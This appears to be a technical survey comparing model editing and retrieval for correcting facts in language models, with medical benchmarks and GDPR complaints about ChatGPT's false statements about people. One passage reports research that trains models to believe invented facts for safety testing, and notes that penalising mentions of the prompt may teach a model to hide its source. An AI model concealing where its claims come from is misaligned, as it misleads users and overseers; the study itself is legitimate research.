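In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested corrections that follow real changes in medical evidence. They took treatment comparisons from HemOnc.org, a database of cancer treatments that clinicians maintain. Each comparison records whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another for a given disease, stage of care and outcome, such as survival. The full benchmark contains 6,196 comparisons from studies published between 1960 and 2026. For their experiments, they used the 283 from 2025 onward, which the models had probably not seen in training, and applied them in 48 weekly batches.

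One comparison concerns patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and sets observation without further treatment against a drug combination called ITd. From each comparison, the researchers built six kinds of question:

| Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Edited | Choose "superior", "inferior" or "no difference" for observation compared with ITd |
| Reworded | The same in slightly different words |
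| Swapped | The same for ITd compared with observation |
| Open comparison | Compare the two treatments in its own words |
| Treatment advice | Propose a treatment, with drugs, timing and doses, given only the disease and stage of care |
| Related condition | Compare two treatments for a different disease, usually a similar cancer |

The researchers tested 12 methods on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B. Before any updates, the models correctly answered 35% of the questions targeted for editing, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o graded the open answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these grades to a scale of 0 to 100. The unedited models scored 67 on open comparisons and 47 on treatment advice.

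The next table shows the change in points after the updates, averaged over the five models. LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR continue training with LoRA. O-LoRA keeps each new update perpendicular to earlier ones, and SEEKR trains again on some earlier examples. IKE retrieves examples of past edits and puts them in the prompt. BM25 retrieves trial abstracts by shared words, and dense retrieval by similar meaning.

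| Method | Edited | Reworded | Swapped | Open comparison | Treatment advice | Related condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −16.9 | −17.7 | −58.8 | −21.2 | −37.8 |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | +11.6 | −5.2 | −59.4 | −18.5 | −27.3 |
| GRACE | +46.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| WISE | +14.5 | +7.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MEMOIR | +60.1 | +51.2 | +13.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.7 |
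| IKE | +50.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | +38.6 | +20.0 | −3.1 | −0.7 | −6.4 |
| O-LoRA | +62.6 | +50.3 | +24.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −6.3 |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | +50.9 | +27.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| BM25 retrieval | +11.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Dense retrieval | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct comparison in prompt | +59.6 | +53.2 | +16.1 | +19.7 | +33.6 | – |
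| Trial abstract in prompt | +27.6 | +19.0 | +23.4 | +18.8 | +39.8 | – |

SEEKR brought the models close to 100% on the edited questions and above 90% on reworded ones. No method improved open comparisons or treatment advice by more than about a point on average. The twelfth method, in which the model writes and refines its own search queries, was no better. The medical models behaved much like the general ones, except that continued training clearly damaged Bio-Medical-LLaMA. That model accounts for almost all of the loss on related conditions in the three LoRA rows.

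Swapped questions are easier than the reversed questions about people and companies because both treatments appear in the prompt. Also, 43% of the comparisons in the full benchmark found no difference, and that answer stays correct when the treatments are swapped. A model could therefore score about 43% by repeating the learned label regardless of order. The models scored 40% before editing and about 67% with SEEKR, so some of that gain reflects learning the relation between the treatments. With MEMOIR they reached 54%, so little of that score can come from learning the relation.

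AlphaEdit did far worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests. This may be because the two studies used different models and settings, and MedKIT involved almost three times as many edits. MedKIT's edited questions also all follow one template and have one of the same three answers, which may make their keys so similar that each edit disturbs the others.

This could also explain why the models forgot so much. When Thede and colleagues retested earlier updates, MEMOIR's gain had shrunk from 47 points to 17 and SEEKR's from 51 to 30. MEMOIR had kept most of 15,000 edits on ZsRE, where the questions differ more from one another.

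### Why the treatment advice stayed the same

The last two rows of the table show that the models could use the evidence when the trial's abstract was in the prompt, which improved treatment advice by 40 points. But automatic retrieval usually failed to find the right abstract. BM25 had it among its top three results for 40% of the edited questions and for none of the requests for treatment advice, which don't name the treatments. Dense retrieval found it for 27% of the edited questions and 3% of the requests.

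But this comparison favors the prompt, because an abstract also identifies the two treatments in question, while an edited model has to recognize without that help that a particular trial is relevant. The grading rules matter too, because advice that doesn't bear on the comparison gets a neutral grade of 3, or 50 on the converted scale. The unedited models averaged 47, so many of their answers may have recommended some third treatment. Where a trial found no difference, there is often no reason for the advice to change.

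The grades also don't measure whether the advice is safe. GPT-4o checked only whether an answer agreed with the trial's result, and did not check doses or contraindications.

To check GPT-4o's grades, two clinicians rated 100 answers by the same rules. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 on open comparisons and 0.62 on treatment advice. GPT-4o's correlations with their average were 0.83 and 0.64, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. All 100 answers came from Qwen-3-4B with or without evidence in its prompt, so the clinicians didn't rate any from an edited model. The paper calls the two raters independent, but its checklist describes the clinicians involved as coauthors.

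Thede and colleagues also left the hardest kind of change out of their experiments, though they kept it in the published benchmark. In 154 of the 6,196 comparisons, studies of the same question reached different results. Doctors need to weigh the evidence most carefully when studies conflict, and an edit that stores a single answer can't represent the conflict.

This gap between recall and use also appears outside oncology. When the researchers tried four of the methods on general facts from WikiBigEdit, recall rose by 38 to 76 points, but performance on questions that combine several facts did not improve.

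### Medical images

Some medical models also process scans and photographs. *MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,987 edits built from questions about 16 types of medical image. Each edit replaces the right answer with a similar wrong one.

In three general models that accept images, most methods scored over 97% on the edited questions and over 90% when the researchers added misleading or ambiguous wording. But the best scores were only 35% to 62%, depending on the model, on questions whose answers follow from the edited one. All methods except MEND changed most of the answers about unrelated images. In LLaVA, for example, MEND kept 92% of these answers and fine-tuning the language part kept 19%.

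These edits again insert errors, so they don't test whether an image model gives up a firmly held mistake.

### Is a missed exam question a misconception?

A missed exam question may be just a bad guess, whereas a misconception leads the model to give the same wrong answer in many situations. The dental case looks more like a misconception, because the model came back to "amalgam" and argued for it. To check, an operator can reword the question, reorder the options or remove them, and see whether the model gives the same wrong answer.

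The models lacked most of the trial results in MedKIT before editing, since they began at the level of guessing. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, facts about events after the training cutoff held best. If adding this kind of fact doesn't change a model's treatment advice, an edit against a widespread old recommendation could have even more trouble. For example, years of articles recommend a daily aspirin to healthy older people, and Ma and colleagues found that the old facts about popular subjects often return after an edit when the prompt is reworded.

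### What a clinical test would have to show

For the aspirin belief, a convincing test would need to establish the following:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model holds the belief | Before the edit, it recommends starting aspirin to healthy people over 60 in several wordings |
| The advice changes | It stops doing so in free-text answers about patients that clinicians describe, even if the question doesn't mention aspirin |
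| Neighboring advice survives | It still recommends aspirin after a heart attack and still warns against giving it to children with flu |
| The correction lasts | It gives the same advice after later edits, and when a user pastes in an old leaflet |
| The next revision works | If the recommendation changes again, a new edit fully replaces this one |

Such a test also has to be large, because a rare failure can still harm someone. If a model gives the old advice in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is

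(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1%, a test needs at least 299 cases for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 5%. A hundred cases without a failure would rule out only rates above about 3% at the same level of confidence. An operator who corrects 50 beliefs to the 1% standard would need almost 15,000 answers, and clinicians would have to judge most of them.

Thede and colleagues warn against treating MedKIT scores as a sign that a model is ready for patients. Before any clinical use, they call for tests on clinician-written questions, continuous monitoring as updates accumulate, and a model that declines to answer when its recommendation could do harm. The tests should also include the unedited model with the current guideline in its prompt. If that model gives better advice, as it did with the trial abstracts, the operator has little reason to edit the weights.

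## When does supplying the correct fact at answer time work better?

In most direct comparisons, a model with the correct fact in its prompt answers better than a model with the fact edited into its weights. Using the prompt depends on finding the right fact, which is hard when the question doesn't resemble it. Editing the weights also has advantages, mainly faster answers, but researchers have measured few of them.

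### One fact, two routes

Suppose again that an operator wants a model to name Keir Starmer instead of Rishi Sunak. The operator can edit the weights once, or add a sentence about Starmer to a store of corrections. With the store, a retriever finds the stored sentence closest to each question and adds it to the prompt.

The two routes fail in different places:

| Route | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
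| Retrieval | It finds nothing useful | A request for a G7 guest list doesn't resemble the sentence about Starmer |
| Retrieval | It finds the wrong passage | A question about the French prime minister brings up Starmer |
| Retrieval | The model prefers its own memory | The prompt names Starmer, but the model writes "Sunak" |
| Edit | The correction doesn't generalize | The model names Starmer for one wording and Sunak for another |
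| Edit | The edit does damage | The model gets other facts about the United Kingdom wrong |

A retrieval system has to find the correction, accept it as relevant and use it. Its success rate is therefore roughly

P(found) · P(accepted, if found) · P(used, if accepted)

If each step works 95% of the time, the system answers 86% of such questions correctly, and 74% of questions that need two corrections. But an operator who keeps a record of the prompts can see which step failed, whereas a failed edit leaves no such record.

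### From examples in the prompt to SCR

Researchers have tried supplying the correct fact at answer time since at least 2023. IKE, from that year, puts the new fact in the prompt with examples of other edits, which show the model when to use a new fact and when to ignore it. MeLLo, also from 2023, splits chained questions into steps.

*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposed a simpler method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which needs no training. A retriever picks the stored facts closest to the question, and the model checks whether they are relevant. If they are, the model answers with those facts in its prompt. Otherwise the prompt contains only the question, so the prompt for a question about France should not mention Starmer.

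They also tested ten editing methods and found that none did well on all four measures. They advise against changing weights for small updates, partly because nobody can list everything that a change affects. Someone who records a new US president, for example, is unlikely to also record which school the president's grandchild attends.

### The broadest comparison

The broadest test of SCR against editing is in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Three of the paper's five authors created SCR, so the test isn't independent.

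The study compared SCR and GRACE with nine methods that change or add weights, including ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND and WISE. It tested single edits and series of edits on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave free-form answers, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. Its judgments matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

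One of the six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a Llama model that further training has taught to reason before it answers. These are its results on ZsRE, in percent. All columns except the last give scores after a series of edits:

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded | Follow-up | Unrelated | Average | Average, single edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
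| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 13.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 | 60.2 | 56.6 |

The scores for unrelated questions are low partly because even the unedited model matches the fixed reference answers only 15.5% of the time. Compared with that baseline, SCR lost nothing, while AlphaEdit lost about half of the right answers. The low baseline also means that a method that made every correction work and left all other answers alone would average 78.9%, not 100%. Unrelated questions account for only about 2 of the 36 points between AlphaEdit and SCR, and the rest comes from questions that depend on the correction.

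The other models show a similar gap. After all the ZsRE edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 69.5% of the edited questions correctly with AlphaEdit and 84.4% with SCR. On follow-up questions, it scored 8.6% with AlphaEdit and 46.4% with SCR. The researchers also tested event descriptions from ELKEN. SCR received the original descriptions, and GPT-4o converted them into triples for the editing methods. On questions that depend on the events, Llama scored 14.2% with AlphaEdit and 53.0% with SCR.

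### Where retrieval did worse

The paper states that retrieval beat every weight-editing method in all the conditions it tested. That is true of most of the average scores, but not of every measure. After single edits, Qwen3-14B answered 68.5% of the edited questions correctly with ROME, a weight-editing method, but only 49.3% with SCR, which uses retrieval. With the whole dataset in its store, SCR reached 85.4%. The paper doesn't explain why SCR did so much worse with one stored fact, when the retriever had no other fact to confuse it with.

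SCR also changed answers that should have stayed the same. After a series of corrections, only 46% of its answers to unrelated questions matched the unedited model's answers word for word, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit, 67% for WISE and 100% for GRACE. Some of these changes are harmless rewordings, but SCR can also lower accuracy. On a set of false facts from Wikidata, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 29.7% of unrelated questions correctly before any correction and 11.6% with SCR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell only from 30.2% to 28.4%. SCR relies on the model to select relevant facts, so Llama-2 may be worse at rejecting irrelevant ones.

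Not every editing method harmed the model's general abilities, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, it averaged 50.7% after ten edits and 0% after 100. AlphaEdit's main weakness in this model was that its corrections didn't work well.

### Reasoning a way out of the edit

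AlphaEdit corrected far fewer facts in the DeepSeek model than in the ordinary Llama model of the same size. After 200 edits, the Llama model still answered 84% of the edited questions correctly. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* includes written-out cases that suggest how reasoning can undo an edit.

One edit placed the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation, "Hornax". The edited model first produced the new name, then treated it as the star's name and answered that the constellation was Hercules, the old answer. Another edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model wrote "Dagobert?", then "Wait, no", and then a long argument for Clovis I, an invented answer that matched neither the edit nor the old fact.

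In a third case, the edit named Darius III as the spouse of Atreus. The model repeated this claim, then wrote that one name was Persian and the other Greek, and that the two were not married. After a fourth edit, the model was asked for the name of Kanye West's child, but it instead discussed a film role that West never played.

In each case the edit changed the first words of the reasoning but not the knowledge the model drew on afterwards. A correction in the prompt has an advantage here because the model can reread it at every step.

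However, all four edits insert false facts, and a careful reasoner should doubt that Atreus married a Persian king. A true correction would give the model fewer reasons for doubt. The paper also doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurs, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

### The dimensional-collapse argument

The researchers also propose a reason why small edits can do widespread damage. Consider a layer with the output

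h = φ(Wx)

where x is the input and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. An edit changes W to W + ΔW and shifts the output by Δh. How serious the shift is may depend on how much the output normally varies in that direction.

To measure this, the researchers ran n = 100,000 texts through each model and collected the outputs. Singular value decomposition then gives perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ that measures how much the outputs vary along it. The typical size of the output in direction uₖ is σₖ/√n. If cₖ = uₖᵀΔh is the part of the shift in that direction, the relative change is

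Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical size is about 0.96 in the strongest direction and 0.00000002 in the weakest. A shift of 0.01 is therefore about 1% of the typical size in the strongest direction and about 400,000 times the typical size in the weakest.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The outputs hardly vary in some directions. This is the "dimensional collapse" of the name.
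- A single edit shifts the output so little that Δh is approximately proportional to ΔW.
- The directions stay the same from one edit to the next.

If T similar edits push in the same direction, the relative change grows to about T times that of one edit. The researchers' measurements show that the third assumption fails in long series of edits, because the weak directions drift quickly. They expect this to make the damage worse, and describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

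The main difficulty is that a large relative change may not matter. A shift of 0.01 is the same absolute size in both directions, and in the weak one it may not affect later layers. The paper acknowledges that a large Rₖ doesn't by itself mean the model will fail. In its measurements of layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME raised Rₖ above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions, yet about 80% of single edits with these methods succeeded. The average Rₖ of 339 comes almost entirely from one direction, where the value is 1.38 million.

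The three methods also shifted the outputs of layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 by average amounts that matched to two decimal places. This agreement is suspicious because ROME changes one layer and the other two change several, so the measurement may partly reflect something other than the edits.

As edits accumulated, the number of successful ones fell while Rₖ rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But any quantity that grows with the number of edits would correlate with success in this way. For AlphaEdit, Rₖ had no significant link to performance. The test scores are therefore much better evidence for retrieval than the theory.

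### When retrieval brings up the wrong fact

A wrong passage does most harm in a chained question, because every later step builds on it. Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give the example of a system that has to say which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* came from. The model first names Mozart, who composed the opera. The retriever then returns a correction about a different work, that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*. The system treats this as a contradiction, replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry and answers "France". (The author of the original play, Beaumarchais, was French too, so the answer is right by accident.)

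Tree of Editing (2026) follows several lines of reasoning instead of one. For each unfinished line, the language model writes three possible sub-questions and answers them. The system retrieves the closest stored correction for each, and a small separate model classifies the correction as supporting the answer, contradicting it or being unrelated to it. If the correction is unrelated, the original answer stays. Otherwise the correction replaces it. The system then scores the results and continues with the best two. The method uses a separate model to classify corrections because language models tend to favor information that agrees with their memory.

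The table shows the share of chained questions from MQuAKE that each method answered correctly, in percent:

| Model | MeLLo | Best other retrieval method | Tree of Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.4 | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 33.1 | 36.6 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.2 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 58.7 | 60.8 |

The search clearly beats MeLLo, but it only slightly outperforms the best alternative, and does worse than it in GPT-4o-mini. Its score also depends on the wording of the questions, and fell to 27.9% in Llama-3 and 13.9% in Qwen2.5 with longer versions of the same questions. ROME scored only 4.0% in Llama-3 even with the original wording.

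Tree of Editing's clearer benefit is that it largely preserves accuracy on unrelated questions. On a second benchmark, DUNE, Llama-3 answered 65.2% of these questions correctly without editing, 61.4% with Tree of Editing and 15.0% with MeLLo. A system that always retrieves something therefore needs a good way to judge whether what it retrieves is relevant.

The search takes more computation per question. It generates three sub-questions per line, keeps two lines and goes at most five levels deep, so it can ask up to 27 sub-questions, while a single chain of four facts needs four. Guo and colleagues suggest running the lines in parallel on several processors, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

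### Does the model believe its prompt?

Retrieving the right passage doesn't help if the model still gives its old answer. On ZsRE, where most facts are obscure, this probably lowers a retrieval system's score by only a few percentage points, judging by how much LightEdit gained from suppressing the old answer. The loss could be larger for famous facts, which resisted corrections given in the prompt in the *LMEnt* tests.

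A model can also repeat a fact from the prompt without treating it as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested this with invented facts, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. They placed each fact in a marked section of the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The original Qwen3-8B followed the false fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of all its answers did so without naming the prompt as the source.

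They then trained the model on documents about many invented facts. Each document came after a statement of its fact in the same marked section. They wanted the model to believe whatever the section contains, including facts it never saw in training. On simple questions about these new facts, the share of answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000.

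When the original model processed an invented fact, its internal states also pointed towards words like "false" and "wrong". This signal almost disappeared in the trained model. But when a user said twice that the answer was wrong, the trained model gave up its belief more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. The original model with the fact in its prompt gave it up even more often, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' findings on prompting.

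The approach worked less well in a larger model. After training on thousands of facts, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the new facts when answering, but mentioned the prompt in most of these answers. Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the prompt, but they warn that this may teach a model to hide its source without changing what it believes.

An operator with a true correction needs much less than this. "According to the information provided, the prime minister is Keir Starmer" is a good answer, and it tells the user where the fact comes from. A model's resistance to invented facts is also often desirable, since the same caution protects it from errors in the stored facts. The problem is that the model may abandon a true correction when a user argues back.

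### What each route costs

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* measured edit and answer times for AlphaEdit and SCR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One AlphaEdit edit took 14 seconds, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time. But SCR took about twice as long to answer each question, because it has to search the store, check the result for relevance and read a longer prompt. This ratio barely changed with the size of the store, from 2.0 with 100 facts to 2.1 with 1,000.

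SCR adds about 0.9 seconds to each question, if the answer times are also in seconds, as they appear to be. AlphaEdit takes 14,070 seconds, or almost four hours, to make a thousand edits, so it saves time overall once users have asked about 15,300 questions. A popular service would reach that number within minutes, but an adviser's tool that answers a hundred questions a day would take five months, and many of the facts might have changed again by then.

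These figures come from answers of at most 50 tokens. The search and the relevance check take about as long for a short answer as for a long one, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer answers. The figures also exclude the time spent on testing. After every batch of edits, an operator has to check again that the rest of the model still works, whereas a new entry in a store can only affect questions that retrieve it.

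### The case for changing the weights

The clearest advantage of an edit is therefore that the model needs no lookup when it answers, and the timing tests confirm this. Other advantages are plausible, but there is less evidence for them.

An edited model works without a connection to an outside service, which matters on a phone or in a remote clinic. This is an advantage over retrieval only if the corrected facts are stored on another device, and a few thousand sentences fit on any device that can run a language model. None of the comparisons measured how editing and retrieval perform on such devices.

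An edit also stays with the model when a company publishes the weights. The company can't control what other people put in the prompt, so a correction that exists only in its own store never reaches them. People who download the model can still edit it again.

The most interesting argument for editing the weights is that a belief stored there can shape a model's reasoning even when nothing prompts a lookup. A request for a G7 guest list is unlikely to make a retriever return the correction about Starmer, whereas a model that has really learned the fact could use it anyway. Slocum and colleagues produced such beliefs by training models on many documents, though the facts were invented. Prompting also worked on most of their indirect tasks, but the fact was already in the prompt, so no retriever had to find it.

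MedKIT tested this harder case, and neither automatic retrieval nor edits improved the treatment advice. None of the studies discussed here ran a fair comparison, which would give one model a store of corrections, train another on varied documents about the same true facts, and test both on the same indirect tasks.

### Choosing a route and combining the two

Retrieval is the better first choice for an operator who controls the prompt when facts change often, when a wrong correction has to be easy to withdraw, or when users need to see a source. It is also better for questions that combine a correction with other facts, if the system splits the questions into steps. WikiBigEdit shows that ordinary retrieval without this splitting fails on most two-step questions. An operator with only a few corrections can put them all in every prompt, which avoids the risk of retrieving the wrong one.

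Changing the weights makes more sense for a short list of stable facts that many tasks rely on implicitly, or when the model must answer many questions quickly. It is the only option for someone who distributes a model and can't control how others use it. On the evidence so far, training on varied documents works better for these purposes than a quick edit with ROME or AlphaEdit, though it takes more work per fact.

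Using both routes for the same facts doesn't seem to help. The researchers behind *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* gave edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct access to SCR's store and compared them with the unedited model using SCR. These are the averages over the four measures, in percent:

| Corrections | SCR alone | AlphaEdit and SCR | MEMIT and SCR | ROME and SCR |
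|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 51.5 |
| 100 | 60.4 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 1,000 corrections, adding AlphaEdit barely changed the score on edited questions but lowered the score on follow-up questions from 46.3% to 29.5%. Retrieval also can't repair a model that edits have already broken. MEMIT and ROME scored zero even with retrieval.

A more promising way to combine the two approaches is to train the model once to use corrections and keep the corrections as text. KEDAS works this way, and so does Sutradhar and Roger's model for invented facts, though they intend it for safety tests, not public use. When a new prime minister takes office, the operator of such a system changes one stored sentence without changing the weights.

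## What do operators do today when a deployed model states something false?

OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from repeating a false statement about a person by having the model search the web, blocking the statement, or filtering the training data for the next model. None of these changes the deployed model's weights. The company may also try fine-tuning, which does change them. OpenAI described these measures to Canadian privacy regulators, whose account mentions no targeted weight edit. Other developers may work differently, and a company could edit a model without announcing it.

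False statements about people are a useful test case because Europeans have a legal right to demand that companies correct them. That right covers a wrong date of birth, for example, while nobody can force an operator to fix errors such as a wrong date for a battle.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that aren't. Under Article 16, the right to rectification, a person can demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them.

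Neither article mentions language models, so it is debatable whether a company must correct the weights or only the answers. It is also uncertain whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Jansen argued in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual.

Warning users about errors doesn't seem to be enough to satisfy European regulators. In May 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board found that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

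### A birth date and an invented murder

In April 2024 the privacy nonprofit noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but that would also block all other information about him.

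In its announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, order the company to show the complainant the data it holds about him, and fine it. The authority first tried to settle the matter, then decided that it wasn't solely responsible. In January 2025 the case reached a complaint-handling unit of the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025, and no later decision is known.

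In the second, more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it gave his real home town and the right number and gender of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer once OpenAI had it search the web for people users ask about, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) explains. But noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, and that the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to users.

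noyb therefore asked the Norwegian authority in March 2025 to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces such results. It also suggested a fine. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing Holmen's case and researching ways to make its models more accurate. The Irish commission has since taken the lead here too. About 20 months after the filing, towards the end of 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending.

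### Hiding an output or changing a belief

Canadian privacy regulators found that, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information about themselves. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* in May 2026 with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.

OpenAI told the regulators how it handles a request to correct a false statement about a person. The person describes the error and sends links to the chats. OpenAI checks that the information concerns this person, not someone with the same name, and that the model produces it. It also considers whether the person is a public figure. If the statement is false, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model. Where that isn't possible, it puts the person's name or another verified detail on a blocklist, and filters look for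 that entry in prompts and answers. If OpenAI can't verify that the information belongs to the person, it neither corrects nor blocks it. The regulators received no figures on how often verification succeeds, and they give none on how often fine-tuning works.

When someone requests a correction, OpenAI can now nudge the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. It can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest of the answer. In 2024 it had told noyb that it couldn't do this. OpenAI has also introduced a tool that masks private information in training data, and has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

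| Measure | What it changes | Effect on the belief in the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The text the model reads before it answers | None |
| Block on a name | Whether ChatGPT answers at all | None |
| Block on one detail | One part of the answer | None |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | May change it |
| Filtered training data | What later models learn | None |

An operator can also write a correction into the system prompt, which affects the belief in the same way as a web search. The regulators don't say whether OpenAI does this for individual facts, or how it makes the model more likely to search.

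Searching the web reduces errors. In OpenAI's own tests, 3.7% of the claims GPT-5-Thinking made in biographies were false without web access and 1.0% were false with it. The biographies were of notable people, about whom there is plenty to find. A search may find nothing useful about a private person like Holmen, and the regulators also point out that the model doesn't always search.

To find out whether a correction has changed a model's belief, testers have to ask the same model again with search and filters switched off. OpenAI can do this with its own models, but outsiders can't be sure they have removed every filter.

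The federal commissioner accepted that the new measures together give people an adequate way to correct what the models say about them, on the understanding that OpenAI keeps improving those measures, and didn't require a change to the belief itself. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI also agreed to explain within six months how users can challenge the accuracy of an answer. The Irish commission could demand more than the federal commissioner did if it accepts noyb's argument about internal data.

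### Is there a belief to correct?

The birth date fits the triple that editing methods need, but the murder story doesn't. The model may never have associated Holmen with a crime, and may have made up a story because it had little information about the name. In that case there is no particular false belief to edit, and the right answer is "I don't know". Models that learned about events from a description were worse at giving that kind of answer than at giving a new name. A model edited to deny the murder could also still invent a different crime.

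OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can't remove the influence of a single piece of training data. Training adjusts billions of weights over many steps, each dependent on the earlier ones, and the company has no record of which data changed which weights. This is a good reason why it can't undo the effect of a particular document, but it doesn't rule out a weight edit, because the editing method ROME computes its change from the model's current keys and values and needs no record of the training data.

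The editing experiments give better reasons for caution, because corrections often failed on reworded questions and long series of edits damaged the model. Even a successful edit might not satisfy noyb, because it may override the old fact without removing it from the weights.

### Who can edit the weights?

ROME and AlphaEdit change a model's weights directly, so only someone who has the weights can use them. That is the developer or, for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's API only sends and receives text. It can put corrections in the prompt, add retrieval or filter the answers, but it can't read the model's hidden states or edit its weight matrices. If the host offers fine-tuning, the company can supply corrected examples, but the host computes the weight change.

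Open-weight models, which outsiders can edit, may also need editing more than hosted models do. OpenAI tested its models without web access on factual questions about people. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered 15.5% correctly, while GPT-4.5, which OpenAI hosts, answered 70% correctly.

An edit to a downloaded model corrects only that copy. When the developer releases a new version, the operator has to test for the error again and may have to repeat the edit.

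### Repairing one error in an open-weight model

Suppose an operator runs an open-weight model that gives Rishi Sunak's birthplace as London instead of Southampton. The following steps are inferred from studies of model editing and are not an established procedure.

To confirm the error, the operator turns off retrieval, removes the system prompt and asks for the birthplace in ten or more wordings, several times each. If the model answers "London" almost every time, it holds a false belief. If its answers vary, its weights may store no consistent answer, or they may already store the correct one. The operator should also check the correction against a reliable source, because any mistake in it will be harder to notice after a successful edit.

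**Write the tests before the edit.** Otherwise it is tempting to choose questions that the edited model happens to pass. For this error they could look like this:

| Test | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What is Rishi Sunak's native city? | Southampton |
| Reversal | Was Rishi Sunak born in Southampton? Was he born in London? | Yes; no |
| Consequence | In which English county was Sunak born? | Hampshire |
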